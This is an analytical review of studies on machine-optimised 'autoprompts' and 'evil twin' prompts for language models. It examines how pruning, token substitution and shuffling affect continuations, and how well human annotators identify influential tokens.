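This loss does not depend on how natural the prompt is, so the search can put any two tokens next to each other inside the prompt without a penalty for unnatural text. But the first term, −log P(t₁ | p), depends on how likely t₁ is to follow the prompt, and an unsuitable last token can make that term large.

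Models also seem to have a fairly direct way of using the last token. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for small sets of parameters that can predict the next token from the current one alone. When all but 0.17% of Pythia-1B's non-embedding parameters were set to zero, the model's surprisals (negative log-probabilities) had a correlation of 0.959 with those calculated from pair frequencies. Removing these subnetworks from the full models made their predictions much worse. If the last token often precedes t₁ in ordinary text, it can probably raise the probability of t₁ this way, whatever the other nine tokens are. However, Chang and Bergen did not test autoprompts, and their largest models have about a billion parameters.

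How autoprompts were selected adds to the effect. Only exact matches counted, so t₁ had to be the most probable next token. Searches that got stuck with an awkward last token were probably more likely to fail and be left out of the data.

Leaving the prompt's own probability out of the loss allows the search to produce gibberish inside the prompt, but the starting point also matters. Nando Tezoh and colleagues added this probability to the loss and searched for ten-token prompts for 371 question-and-answer pairs on a small Llama model. When Greedy Coordinate Gradient started from random tokens, its prompts were still much less fluent than real questions. They came much closer to the fluency of real questions when the search started from a question that another model had written, perhaps because a search that swaps single tokens has trouble turning a random string into a sentence.

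### Which tokens pruning keeps

Rakotonirina and colleagues classified 28.4% of the tokens in all the Pythia-6.9B autoprompts as non-linguistic. This figure and the shares given earlier for pruned tokens (46.6%) and kept ones (24.1%) imply that pruning deleted about 31% of the non-linguistic tokens and 14% of the words and word fragments. Non-linguistic tokens were thus about twice as likely to be superfluous, but pruning kept more than two-thirds of them.

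This classification is only a rough guide to what people can read. It counts the opening quotation mark that ends the film prompt as non-linguistic and the fragment "embry" as language-like. Characters outside the basic Latin set also count as non-linguistic, so a Russian word presumably would too. Nando Tezoh and colleagues print a garbled prompt that contains "tennis" and "наиболее", Russian for "most". The original question asks who has the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the answer is Roger Federer.

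To see which individual tokens pruning tends to keep or delete, Rakotonirina and colleagues used local mutual information, a score for how strongly two things go together. The formula, as given by Evert (2011), in *Statistical Association and Multiword Expressions*, is

local MI = O × log₂(O / E)

where O is the number of times the two things occur together and E is the number expected by chance, which is the product of their separate totals divided by the overall total. In the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, "of the" occurs 9,702 times and chance predicts about 2,187, so the score is about 20,850. "Is to" occurs 260 times, but chance predicts 267, and the score is about −9. The two words often meet only because both are common.

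For pruning, the two things are a token and whether the program deletes it. Suppose a data set has 1,000 tokens and the program deletes 200 of them.

| Token | Occurrences | Deleted (O) | Expected (E) | O / E | Local MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 19.0 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 4.6 |

The program deletes C every time, but C occurs only twice. Multiplying by O keeps such rare cases from topping the list, so A ranks first.

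In the real data, the ten most typically kept tokens are "British", "led", "King", "West", "remained", "inaugural", "five", the letter "V", a hyphen and a comma. The ten most typically deleted are "was", "for", "The", "on", "In", "be", "not", an opening bracket, a bullet point and a dash. The autoprompts therefore seem to depend more on words with their own meaning than on grammatical words, which makes sense if the prompts contain little grammar.

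However, the list of kept tokens is weak evidence about any particular word. The 208 autoprompts contain only about 2,080 tokens, so few words can occur often. Pruning also keeps about 81% of tokens, so a token that occurs five times has about a 35% chance of surviving all five times by luck. The list of deleted tokens is more reliable because deletion is less common. A token that occurs five times would be deleted every time by luck in about one in 4,000 cases.

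A token's place in the prompt can matter more than its identity. "Be" and the opening bracket are among the most typically deleted tokens in autoprompts but among the most typically kept in the Wikipedia passages. The tokens typically kept in the passages also include "is", "after", "which" and "she", which all need something after them. Many of these tokens may have been kept simply because they came last.

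### Rare tokens, nouns and punctuation

Melamed and colleagues compared evil twins with training text for the two models whose training data they had, their word-level model and Pythia-1.4B. The twins use rarer tokens than the natural prompts do, and they use them more evenly. In ordinary text a few tokens, such as "the" and the full stop, make up a large share of the total, and frequency falls off steeply from there. The researchers measured the difference with normalised entropy:

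normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log V

where pᵢ is the share of token *i* and V is the number of different tokens. It is 1 if all tokens are equally common. If one of four tokens makes up 70% of a text and the others 10% each, it is 0.68.

| Model | Natural prompts | Evil twins |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level model | 0.7102 | 0.8968 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.7988 | 0.9338 |

Garbled prompts don't need to repeat words like "the" as English sentences do. The rarity of their tokens is harder to interpret. Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained, meaning that the model has seen too little of them to process them normally, and that this gives them a stronger signal during the search. But most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a string of random tokens would also be mostly rare ones. The researchers compare the garbled prompts only with natural prompts on these measures.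 A comparison with random strings would show whether the search prefers rare tokens.

Rare tokens can still be readable. One twin for the word-level model is made of easily understood words, including "mitten", "visor" and "puzzle", but the string as a whole makes no sense.

The same researchers used a program to label each token's part of speech, then grouped the tokens by influence score. Apart from the top-ranked punctuation in base models, mentioned earlier, nouns are the largest class at every level of influence, including the lowest, so being a noun does not set an influential token apart. Such programs are also designed for sentences and may label unfamiliar strings as nouns by default.

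The punctuation result fits the boundary statistics. The natural prompt "At around 10:30 a.m.," ends in a comma, and so does its twin for Pythia-1.4B, whose most influential token combines a dollar sign, a bracket and a comma. The twin has to lead to the same outputs as the natural prompt, and these continue a sentence after a comma, so a token ending in a comma works well. In the published examples, the twins of full sentences end in a full stop or an exclamation mark.

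### Three meanings of "intelligible"

A token can be called intelligible because people recognise it as a word or symbol, because it fits what comes next, or because it indicates what the continuation is about. A token can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

| Token and continuation | Recognisable? | Fits the next token? | Indicates the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "they", before "attack the body's own tissues" | yes | yes | no |
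| "antibodies", earlier in the same autoprompt | yes | no | yes |
| opening quotation mark, before "The film is a mess" | yes | yes | no |
| "embry", just before that quotation mark | no | no | no |

The share of non-linguistic tokens roughly indicates whether tokens are recognisable. The boundary frequencies measure whether the last token fits what comes next. Rakotonirina and colleagues call the last token "often intelligible", and their corpus evidence supports that description only in the sense that the token fits what follows. None of the statistics measures whether a token indicates the topic. The only evidence for that is examples and the tendency of pruning to keep content words.

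### An example: "they attack the body's own tissues"

One autoprompt for Pythia-6.9B starts with "autoimmune", a comma, a quotation mark and "antibodies". Some symbols, an end-of-document marker and the string "arthyhatic:_" follow, and the last token is "they". The model continues with "attack the body's own tissues."

The last token, "they", explains why the verb is plural ("attack" rather than "attacks") but not why the verb is "attack", since "they are" and "they were" are far more common in ordinary text. Something earlier in the prompt must have made "attack" more likely than these alternatives. The obvious candidates are "autoimmune" and "antibodies", since in an autoimmune disease the body's defences attack its own tissues.

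The original passage ends with "an autoimmune reaction causing the body's immune cells to", and the model continues it with the same words. Like "they", "to" calls for a verb. The phrase "causing the body's immune cells" could be pruned, although a human reader would use it to identify what does the attacking. "Autoimmune" may therefore supply much of the topic in both prompts.

This account is plausible, but corpus counts cannot show whether the model's output depends on "autoimmune", "antibodies" or both. Readers who know the output can also easily read too much into such a string. For example, they could see "arthritis", which can be an autoimmune disease, in "arthyhatic".

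Topic words can also lead a reader to predict the wrong answer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues wanted a prompt that makes their model answer "Sebastian Vettel", the name of a Formula 1 driver. One search method produced a string containing "championships", "tyres", "gearbox" and "Sebastian", but the string ends in "Václav Adams", and the answer listed for it is the same name.

How much a readable last token explains depends on how many continuations it allows. "Coincide" makes "with" very likely almost by itself, but it doesn't explain why the output mentions the Garden State Parkway. A pronoun allows thousands of verbs, and a comma or quotation mark allows almost any topic. Common tokens like these easily form frequent pairs with whatever follows, so a boundary pair can look natural even when the last token explains very little about the output. The quotation mark at the end of the film prompt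 explains why the model starts a quotation. The reason it quotes a film review must be in the rest of the prompt, which looks like gibberish, perhaps in the token "critics".

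## What happens when tokens are replaced or reordered

Deleting a token shows whether a prompt needs something in that position, but not whether it needs that particular token. Researchers have tested this by substituting other tokens. Some tokens in an autoprompt have hundreds of working substitutes, while others have only a few related ones. Researchers have also shuffled the tokens of whole prompts, and the shuffled prompts rarely produce the original continuation.

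### Trying 10,000 substitutes for each token

Rakotonirina and colleagues started from the pruned autoprompts, from which they had already removed the tokens that made no difference. They replaced one token at a time with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile, keeping the others unchanged, and ran the model on each variant. A pruned autoprompt for Pythia-6.9B has about eight tokens, so the 208 autoprompts required around 17 million runs.

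They sorted the results by BLEU. Leaving aside adjustments for short texts and for texts with little overlap, the score is

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the new continuation that also occur in the original one. In one autoprompt, replacing "Round" with "22" changed "is transferred to the surrounding water." to "is transferred to the surface of the liquid." If the full stop counts as a word, the new text shares 5 of its 9 words with the original, 3 of its 8 pairs, 2 of its 7 triples and 1 of its 6 four-word sequences. That gives a score of 0.32.

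A replacement has a null effect if the continuation stays exactly the same. The effect is moderate if the continuation changes but scores at least 0.2, and strong if it scores less.

| Replacement | Original continuation | New continuation | BLEU | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tables" → "app" | marble floor is the largest in the world. | unchanged | 1 | null |
| "Anne" → "Im" | to sell it to pay off her debts. | to sell it to a wealthy collector. | 0.32 | moderate |
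| "Parl" → "inster" | the establishment of a police force. | the appointment of a police magistrate. | 0.19 | strong |
| "Sarah" → "bias" | skills to protect herself and others. | skills to protect the user from harm. | 0.15 | strong |
| "creditors" → empty brackets | to sell it to pay off her debts. | to take a break from her work and go for a walk. | 0.02 | strong |

The continuations average only about eight tokens, so a few different words lower the score a lot. A "strong" effect can be anything from a reworded sentence on the same subject to a completely different sentence.

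Most replacements had a strong effect at every position, but at every position except the last, a noticeable share had no effect. This share was larger further from the end of the prompt. Replacing the last token almost always ruined the continuation.

This is stronger evidence that the last token matters than the deletion tests provide. A deletion can fail the exact-match test just because the continuation starts one token later, but such a delay lowers BLEU only slightly. If the model added one extra word and then repeated an eight-word continuation exactly, the BLEU score would be 0.86. Strong effects at the last position must therefore come from larger changes than a short delay.

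### How many substitutes a token has

A token's equivalent set consists of the substitutes that leave the continuation unchanged. Rakotonirina and colleagues found at least one equivalent for 76.4% of the tokens. The sets have 302.8 members on average, but the median is 15.

| | All tokens | Words and word fragments | Non-linguistic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of set | 302.8 | 237.6 | 512.1 |
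| Median size of set | 15 | 9 | 73.5 |
| Share with more than 50 equivalents | about 39% | 34% | 55% |

The number of equivalents varies so widely between tokens that the average, 302.8, is misleading as a typical figure. The median is 15, so half of the tokens have 15 equivalents or fewer, and the other half must have about 600 each on average.

302.8 is still only 3% of the candidates, so replacing a token with a random candidate will usually change the continuation, even if the original token looks like junk. Non-linguistic tokens are more replaceable than words, but 45% of them have 50 or fewer equivalents.

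A token can also have few substitutes because of its position. In a pruned autoprompt of eight tokens, the last token almost never has a substitute. Because it makes up one eighth of the prompt, last tokens could account for about half of the 23.6% of tokens that have no substitute.

The set sizes also depend on which candidates the researchers tried. A list of frequent tokens leaves out rare ones, and Melamed and colleagues found that evil twins contain many rare tokens. If a rare token's closest synonyms are also rare, the test would miss them and the token would seem more specific than it is.

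### Fillers and key tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues distinguish two kinds of token by how many substitutes each has. A filler cannot be deleted but has many substitutes, most of them unrelated to it. A key token has few, and these tend to be related to it in meaning. In their examples, they set the cutoff at 50 substitutes, which would make about 39% of the tokens fillers. The cutoff is a convenience, since nothing suggests that a token with 49 substitutes works differently from one with 51.

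In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and colleagues use "filler" for tokens with minimal effect on the output, as the first version of the central study did. Under the central study's later definition, deleting a filler changes the output.

A prompt can contain a token that can't be removed but can be replaced by many others. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the most frequent substitutes in large equivalent sets are mainly word fragments, digits and parts of names. They suggest that a digit may indicate a quantity or a date, so that 5, 10 and 18 all work, and that "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith" may all stand for a typical North American name. On this account, a filler still contributes some meaning, but only a very general one.

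Some fillers may also matter only because they keep their neighbours apart, which any substitute would do equally well. This could explain sets of substitutes that have nothing in common. If a number matters because it suggests a date, its substitutes should mostly be numbers, but if it only separates its neighbours, many other tokens should work too. The list of common substitutes cannot show which explanation is right because it combines the members of many different sets.

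The equivalents of key tokens are easier to interpret. "Irish" can replace "Ireland", and "Iran" can replace "Tehran". Other substitutions are looser, such as "then" for "before" or "subsequently" for "change". "Meeting", "leaving" and "remaining" can replace "forming", though they share its grammatical form more than its meaning.

The researchers measured how closely the equivalents are related using FastText, which represents words as lists of numbers so that related words have similar numbers. They calculated each token's average similarity to its equivalents, and the average similarity among all members of the set, including the original token. Small sets were more coherent on average by both measures, while large sets often contained unrelated words.

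FastText takes spelling into account as well as context, which may raise the scores for pairs like "Ireland" and "Irish" or for several words ending in "-ing". The measurement also excludes non-linguistic tokens because FastText does not represent them reliably. It therefore supports the claim that key tokens have related substitutes, but not that these substitutes are synonyms.

An equivalent set also applies only to one token in one prompt. "Irish" can replace "Ireland" in a particular autoprompt, for example, but may not work as a replacement elsewhere. Because the researchers replaced only one token at a time, the sets do not show whether several replacements would work together. Two fillers might each have hundreds of substitutes, but replacing both could still make the prompt fail.

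### The same test on natural passages

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the experiment on pruned Wikipedia passages and found the same pattern. The last token was the hardest to replace, and tokens were easier to replace the further they were from the end. The passages also contained key tokens with a few related substitutes and fillers with many unrelated ones.

Someone could make a natural passage look much more like an autoprompt by deleting its unnecessary words and replacing a filler with an unrelated token, without changing how the model continues it. This shows that some odd-looking prompts are close to natural ones. The researchers think it may also suggest how autoprompts form during the search, but the search does not have to start from a natural passage, so it may produce them in a completely different way.

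The control also suggests that filler can mislead readers even in a clear sentence. Someone reading a Wikipedia sentence would assume that every word has a role, and would probably explain the continuation by pointing to several of them. If one of those words has hundreds of unrelated substitutes, the explanation is wrong about that word.

### Signs that tokens contribute separately

Some replacements change only the part of the continuation that seems to correspond to the new token. One autoprompt containing "Phoenix" leads to "making it the largest city in Arizona." Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changes "Arizona" to "Canada". In another autoprompt, replacing "feather" with "bands" changes "as if they were a single bird" to "as if they were a single band". The first change depends on Toronto's location, while the second could be little more than copying.

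The published examples also include two replacements in the autoprompt "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides". When "creditors" is replaced, the continuation no longer mentions debts or a sale, but it still refers to "her". When "Anne" is replaced, the sale remains but "her" is gone. This is consistent with "creditors" supplying the money problems and "Anne" the pronoun. However, each example shows only one of 10,000 replacements for that token, and others may have had different effects.

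Rakotonirina and colleagues call such cases traces of compositionality. In linguistics, an expression is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. To test the idea on a larger scale, they collected all cases in which exactly one word of the continuation changed, about 3% of the total. They used FastText to check whether each token was closer to the old output word or the new one.

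In the example above, "Phoenix" should be closer to "Arizona", and "Toronto" should be closer to "Canada". Across all these cases, the replacement token was closer to the new word 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token.

This is weak evidence. If the tokens had no relation to the output words, both figures should be around 50%. The 48% figure is so close to this that, by this measure, an original token has almost no detectable connection to the word that disappeared when the token was replaced. The replacement tokens do show a connection, but in 41% of cases they were not closer to the new word.

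The researchers compared the original token and its replacement with the same two output words, so the 11-point difference cannot come from the new words being more similar to everything. However, they give no margin of error for the percentages, and many cases involve the same prompt and position, so the cases are not independent.

The researchers also looked only at cases where one word changed. This selected for sentences that otherwise stayed intact, which is already part of what compositionality would predict. It also excluded changes like the one from "Sarah" to "bias", which affected several words in an understandable way.

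Even a clear result would not settle whether the model combines the meanings of the tokens or simply makes words related to each token more likely, since both might favour "band" after "bands". Changing one part of an autoprompt can change one part of the output, which suggests that the autoprompt does not work only as an indivisible code. This does not show that the model combines the parts as it would in a sentence, and Rakotonirina and colleagues stress that the process looks nothing like natural-language syntax.

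### Using one fixed replacement

Melamed and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Prompts have evil twins*. Replacing single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text generally changed the outputs of evil twins more than those of natural prompts. The effect was strongest in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2.

Much of the apparent conflict with the central study comes from the choice of replacement. If 500 of 10,000 candidate tokens could replace a filler equally well, a randomly chosen substitute would still fail 95% of the time. A placeholder may fail even more often, since it is unlikely to resemble the text a model learned to process. A failed replacement can show that the prompt does not tolerate that substitute, but it cannot show whether the original token was a filler or a key token.

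The measures differ too, since KL divergence also registers changes that leave the most probable continuation intact. But neither difference explains why evil twins did worse than natural prompts. Pruning might explain it. In the central study, pruning had removed a much larger share of the natural passages than of the autoprompts before the replacement test. Melamed and colleagues did not prune either kind of prompt. If their natural prompts contained more words that had little effect on the model's output, more of the replacements would have been harmless. Their prompts were mostly much shorter than Wikipedia passages, however, so it is uncertain how much redundancy they contained. Running the fixed-replacement test before and after pruning would show how much of the difference is due to pruning.

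### What shuffling does to task prompts

Four studies have tested the effect of shuffling an autoprompt's tokens. Ishibashi and colleagues used RoBERTa and the ten-token prompts for judging how two sentences are related. One of these prompts, "diagnoses undert fueling Hist setups prev bound advertisers paper records", has no obvious order. Yet shuffling four such prompts ten times each lowered average accuracy on CommitmentBank from 68.3% to 54.2%. Accuracy tended to be lower when it took more insertions, deletions and substitutions to turn the original prompt into the shuffled one.

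Accuracy with manual prompts fell only from 95.1% to 92.7%. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that searched prompts depend more on token order, but the comparison is not a fair test of that. The manual prompt has just three tokens (a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma), which can be arranged in only six ways, including the original order. The researchers had also trained the whole model on the task with this prompt, whereas they used the AutoPrompt tokens with a model that had no such training. On CommitmentBank, the trained model still reached 94.6% after they deleted all three punctuation marks, so the order of the marks could hardly have mattered much.

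The test set is also small, with only 56 examples. The four searched prompts had accuracies of 69.64%, 75%, 57.14% and 71.43%, or 39, 42, 32 and 40 correct answers. A drop of 14 points means about eight fewer correct answers per prompt.

On the larger data set MNLI, accuracy fell from 37.7% to 34.3% with AutoPrompt and from 65.5% to 59.3% with manual prompts. Both lost about 9% of their original accuracy, but AutoPrompt started close to the one-third expected from guessing, so it could not fall much further before reaching chance. The similar relative losses therefore don't show that the two were equally robust.

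In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina and colleagues found larger losses when they shuffled five-token templates for retrieving facts, such as where an organisation is located. They averaged the results of ten shuffles.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.1% | 11.5% | 23% |
| T5-large | 42.0% | 15.1% | 36% |
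| GPT-2 medium | 18.6% | 6.0% | 32% |

The shuffled templates did worse than always giving the most common answer for each relation, a strategy that ignores the subject of the question and would score 26.9%. As the researchers point out, GPT-2's relatively high share is hard to interpret because its accuracy was low from the start.

Order may matter here because some prompts end in a preposition that comes directly before the answer. One of BERT's templates for locations ends in "headquartered in", and one for manufacturers ends in "marketed by". Randomly shuffling five tokens moves the last one four times out of five, which often separates "in" or "by" from the answer. Deleting the last token also greatly reduced accuracy in the BERT templates, even though BERT can use text on both sides of the gap it fills. Being next to the answer may therefore matter in masked models too.

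The researchers also expected templates that work on several models to depend less on order. Templates made with BERT and T5 together retained 27.9% of their accuracy, compared with 23.0% for those made with BERT alone. But the results varied by six or seven points between shuffles, so this difference is small. The researchers did not shuffle manual templates, so the test cannot show whether searched prompts are more sensitive to order than natural ones.

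### What shuffling does to evil twins and exact continuations

Melamed and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for 100 pairs, each consisting of a natural prompt and its evil twin. They shuffled each prompt several times and measured how much the model's outputs changed from those of the unshuffled prompt. They counted the natural prompt as more order-sensitive if shuffling it usually changed the outputs more than shuffling its twin did. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which this happened, where 50% would mean no overall difference.

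| Model | Search began with arbitrary tokens | Search began with GPT-4's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes from 70M to 6.9B | 100% for each size | not tested |
| Phi-2 | not tested | 97% |
| Gemma-2B, instruction-tuned | 63% | 84% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | not tested | 25% |

In Pythia, the natural prompt was more sensitive than its evil twin in essentially every pair, the opposite of what Ishibashi and colleagues found for RoBERTa. In Mistral, the evil twins were usually more sensitive. Melamed and colleagues report no significant difference for Vicuna, but the 95% confidence interval for the twins that started from GPT-4's guess is 29% to 48%, which excludes 50%.

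The starting point of the search may matter because a twin can keep whole phrases from GPT-4's guess. One Vicuna twin contains "data model for a driver on a", which shuffling would break up. This might explain why the Vicuna twins were more sensitive to order when the search began with a guess, but the Gemma twins were less sensitive to order in that case.

In the central study, Rakotonirina and colleagues expected the last token to be tied to its position and the earlier tokens to be fairly free to move. To test this, they shuffled each pruned autoprompt and each pruned natural passage ten times, both with all tokens free to move and with the last token fixed. The table shows the average BLEU score against the original continuation.

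| Model | Autoprompt, all shuffled | Autoprompt, last token fixed | Natural passage, all shuffled | Natural passage, last token fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

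Keeping the last token in place gave a statistically significant improvement for the autoprompts of every model. For the five models other than Pythia-6.9B, the researchers confirmed that keeping a random earlier token in place did not help as much. But the scores remained very low, which shows that the order of the other tokens matters too. The researchers had expected only the last token's position to matter.

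BLEU scores vary around these averages. For Pythia-6.9B with the last token fixed, the standard deviation is 0.11, almost twice the mean. Since BLEU cannot be negative, most scores must be close to zero and a few much higher. Some autoprompts may therefore be more like lists of keywords than others.

### Why the shuffling results disagree

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* cites Ishibashi and colleagues and the first evil-twins study as evidence that optimised prompts are more sensitive to changes than natural ones. This does not always hold for token order. In Pythia and Phi-2, the evil-twins study found that optimised prompts were less sensitive to reordering than natural ones. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

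One difference between the studies is what they count as a natural prompt. Ishibashi and colleagues compared ten tokens found by search with three punctuation marks in a model they had trained for the task. The evil-twins study used full natural prompts, and the central study used passages it had already pruned. A longer, more grammatical prompt has more word order for shuffling to disrupt.

The models may also respond differently to a jumbled request. The three instruction-tuned models in the evil-twins study had lower shares than the base models, Pythia and Phi-2. "Soil two aerate ways name to" is still recognisable as a request for two ways to aerate soil, and a model trained to answer requests may still answer it as one. A base model continues the text from where it stops, so a scrambled ending can produce a very different continuation. This could explain why shuffling did relatively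 little damage to natural prompts in Vicuna and Mistral. Testing the same instructions on a base model and its instruction-tuned version would separate the effect of tuning from other differences between model families.

The measures also differ in strictness. In a classification task, the right answer only has to stay ahead of two others when the prompt is shuffled. In the fact-retrieval task, the right word has to come first out of thousands, which may be one reason the losses there were larger. BLEU requires the model to reproduce much of a sentence. KL divergence reflects any change in the output probabilities, but the evil-twins study used it only to rank the two prompts in each pair. A share of 100% therefore shows which prompt was more sensitive, but not by how much.

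For Pythia, the two studies that included natural prompts agree more than they may seem to. In the central study, autoprompts were also slightly less sensitive to shuffling than passages were, with slightly higher BLEU scores at all three model sizes. However, both kinds of prompt scored so close to zero when shuffled that BLEU scores barely distinguish them.

### Why an autoprompt is more than a list of keywords

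Shuffling every token in an autoprompt except the last did not leave much of the continuation intact. Autoprompts are therefore not like lists of search terms, which work in roughly the same way in any order. Someone who sees "autoimmune", "antibodies" and "they" may assume that the model picks up the topic from the first two words and the grammar from the last, but that doesn't explain why token order matters.

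This result is less surprising given the search procedure. The loss doesn't reward a prompt for working in other arrangements, so the search can exploit any effect of position or neighbouring tokens, even one with no counterpart in grammar.

Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that autoprompts contain short sequences that need to stay together, some of which may be single words split into several tokens. To look for these, the researchers took pairs of neighbouring tokens from the autoprompts, leaving out the last position, and kept those that occur in the Pile in either order. The autoprompt's order was the more frequent one for 60.5% of these pairs. Chance would give about 50%, so autoprompts have some natural local order, but not much. The comparison leaves out the many pairs that never occur in the Pile.

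Research on a different kind of text supports the idea that breaking words apart matters. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. When the researchers shuffled the words in these steps, accuracy on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was still between 62% and 90%. Shuffling individual tokens reduced it to 1.33% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 3.33% for GPT-OSS-120B, about as low as without the steps. Replacing the words with random ones lowered accuracy similarly.

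Those models could evidently use words in almost any order, provided that the words stayed whole. But a written solution is long and may repeat important results, while a pruned autoprompt has only about eight tokens and little redundancy. Many fragments in an autoprompt are also not part of any complete word, so shuffling them does not break a word. The finding makes broken words a plausible part of the explanation, but does not show how large a part.

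Low BLEU scores don't prove that a shuffled prompt loses its topic. In the central study, one token replacement changed the continuation from "in a suicide bombing in Iraq." to "in Iraq", which scored only 0.03, the same as the average for fully shuffled autoprompts. Some shuffled prompts may likewise produce different sentences about the same subject. The results therefore show that a simple list of keywords can't explain the exact continuation, but keywords might still determine its topic.

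None of the four studies shuffled whole words instead of tokens, or checked whether the topic stayed the same when the wording changed. The word-level model that Melamed and colleagues trained on children's stories would suit such a test, because each of its tokens is a whole word that shuffling cannot split. If its shuffled twins still led to stories about the same characters and events, the keyword reading would be partly right.

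## Whether people can pick out the important tokens

Researchers can also check human judgement against the number of working substitutes for each token. If people can partly read an autoprompt, the tokens they consider important should have fewer substitutes than the others. Rakotonirina and colleagues found this pattern when they labelled tokens themselves, but they could see the output while labelling, so the result is much weaker evidence of readability than it may seem.

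### How the researchers labelled tokens

The paper's four authors annotated tokens from the autoprompts for Pythia-6.9B. For each token, an annotator saw the whole autoprompt and its continuation and answered yes or no to whether the token was intuitively important for generating that continuation. The tokens came in random order, and at least one annotator labeled 1,971 of them.

The paper prints eight examples, including these five.

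| Some words in the autoprompt | Continuation | Token to label | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catholics", "independently" | from the Greek Orthodox Church. | "Greece" | important |
| "State", "serves" | the city of Terre Haute, Indiana. | "Railroad" | important |
| "forests", "habitats" | for many species of birds and mammals. | "leaving" | important |
| "earliest", "metropolitan" | area was still in its infancy. | "dominance" | not important |
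| "Teachers", "Archbishop" | Award for his contributions to education. | "that" | not important |

The label for "Greece" is easy to understand, since the continuation contains "Greek". It is harder to see why "leaving" would matter for a sentence about birds and mammals.

The researchers then compared the labels with the number of substitutes in each token's equivalent set.

| Tokens | Median, important | Median, not important | Average, important | Average, not important |
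|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 35 | 163.4 | 372.2 |
| Words and word fragments | 2 | 23 | 150.8 | 298.7 |
| Non-linguistic | 13.5 | 83 | 268.6 | 538.4 |

The body of the paper gives a median of 15 instead of 35 for the unimportant tokens. This is probably a mistake, because 15 is the median for all tokens. The overall median should be lower than the median for the unimportant tokens, since the important ones have few substitutes.

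The annotators' choices clearly contain some information. The annotators did more than separate words from symbols, because the difference also appears within each class.

The labels are much less accurate for individual tokens. Half of the tokens marked important have at most two substitutes, so the other half must average about 325 to produce the overall average of 163.4. Some of the tokens that looked important to the annotators were therefore easy to replace. The tokens marked unimportant have a median of 35 substitutes, which is below the researchers' cutoff of 50, so more than half of them count as key tokens.

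### How well the annotators agreed

To see whether the labels depended on who assigned them, the researchers compared all four annotators on a subset of 50 tokens. All four agreed on 63.3% of the tokens, and at least three agreed on 89.8%. These percentages correspond to 31 and 44 out of 49 tokens, and no whole number out of 50 gives either figure, so perhaps one token was missing a label.

With only two labels to choose from, annotators will often agree by accident. If each one independently marks a share *p* of the tokens as important, then

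P(all four agree) = p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴

P(at least three agree) = p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p)³

For coin flips, *p* is one half. The paper does not state the actual share of important tokens, but we can estimate it from the average sizes of the equivalent sets. The average for all tokens is 302.8 members, which is about a third of the way from the average for unimportant tokens (372.2) to the average for important ones (163.4). So about a third of the tokens were important, assuming that the averages cover the same tokens.

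| | Coin flips | One third marked important | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 12.5% | 21.0% | 63.3% |
| At least three agree | 62.5% | 70.4% | 89.8% |

People labelling at random would reach about 70%, so the 89.8% is weaker evidence than it seems. The 63.3% agreement among all four is stronger evidence. With only 49 tokens, its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, but it is still far above chance.

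A measure called kappa expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two annotators agreed on about 80% of the tokens on average, compared with 56% expected by chance, which gives

kappa = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

Researchers often describe values like this as moderate agreement.

Some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for words. The same calculation with averages implies that the annotators marked about 41% of words and word fragments as important, but only about 10% of non-linguistic tokens. If they had chosen at random at these rates, all four would have agreed about 27% of the time. The observed agreement is much higher, so they must have also shared some other idea of what matters. However, they had designed the study together, and they could have agreed on an idea that was wrong.

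### The effect of position

Late tokens, especially the last, have fewer substitutes. The last token may also look more important because it often leads naturally into the continuation. An annotator could therefore produce part of the difference in the results by marking the last token, without knowing anything about the others.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the annotators marked the last token of every prompt as important, these tokens would make up about 37% of the important tokens but only about one eighth of all tokens. Only about a fifth of the other important tokens would then need to have two or fewer substitutes for the median to be 2.

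The paper does not break down the labels by position, so it's unclear how close this is to what happened. Comparing important and unimportant tokens in the same position would remove the problem.

Pruning could provide another check. The pruned autoprompts contain only about 1,680 tokens, so the program could presumably delete some of the 1,971 labelled tokens. If the annotators can recognise tokens that matter, they should have marked most of the deletable ones as unimportant.

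### The problem of hindsight

Rakotonirina and colleagues write in their abstract that experts can "reliably identify the most influential tokens in an autoprompt a posteriori". "A posteriori" is an important qualification because it means the experts already knew the output.

One autoprompt contains "Teachers", "Archbishop", "Hamilton" and "Legacy". Someone who sees only the prompt might expect a sentence about the church and pick "Archbishop" as the important token. Once they see that the continuation is about an award for contributions to education, "Teachers" becomes the obvious choice. They have matched a word in the prompt to a word in the output, which doesn't require being able to predict the model's response.

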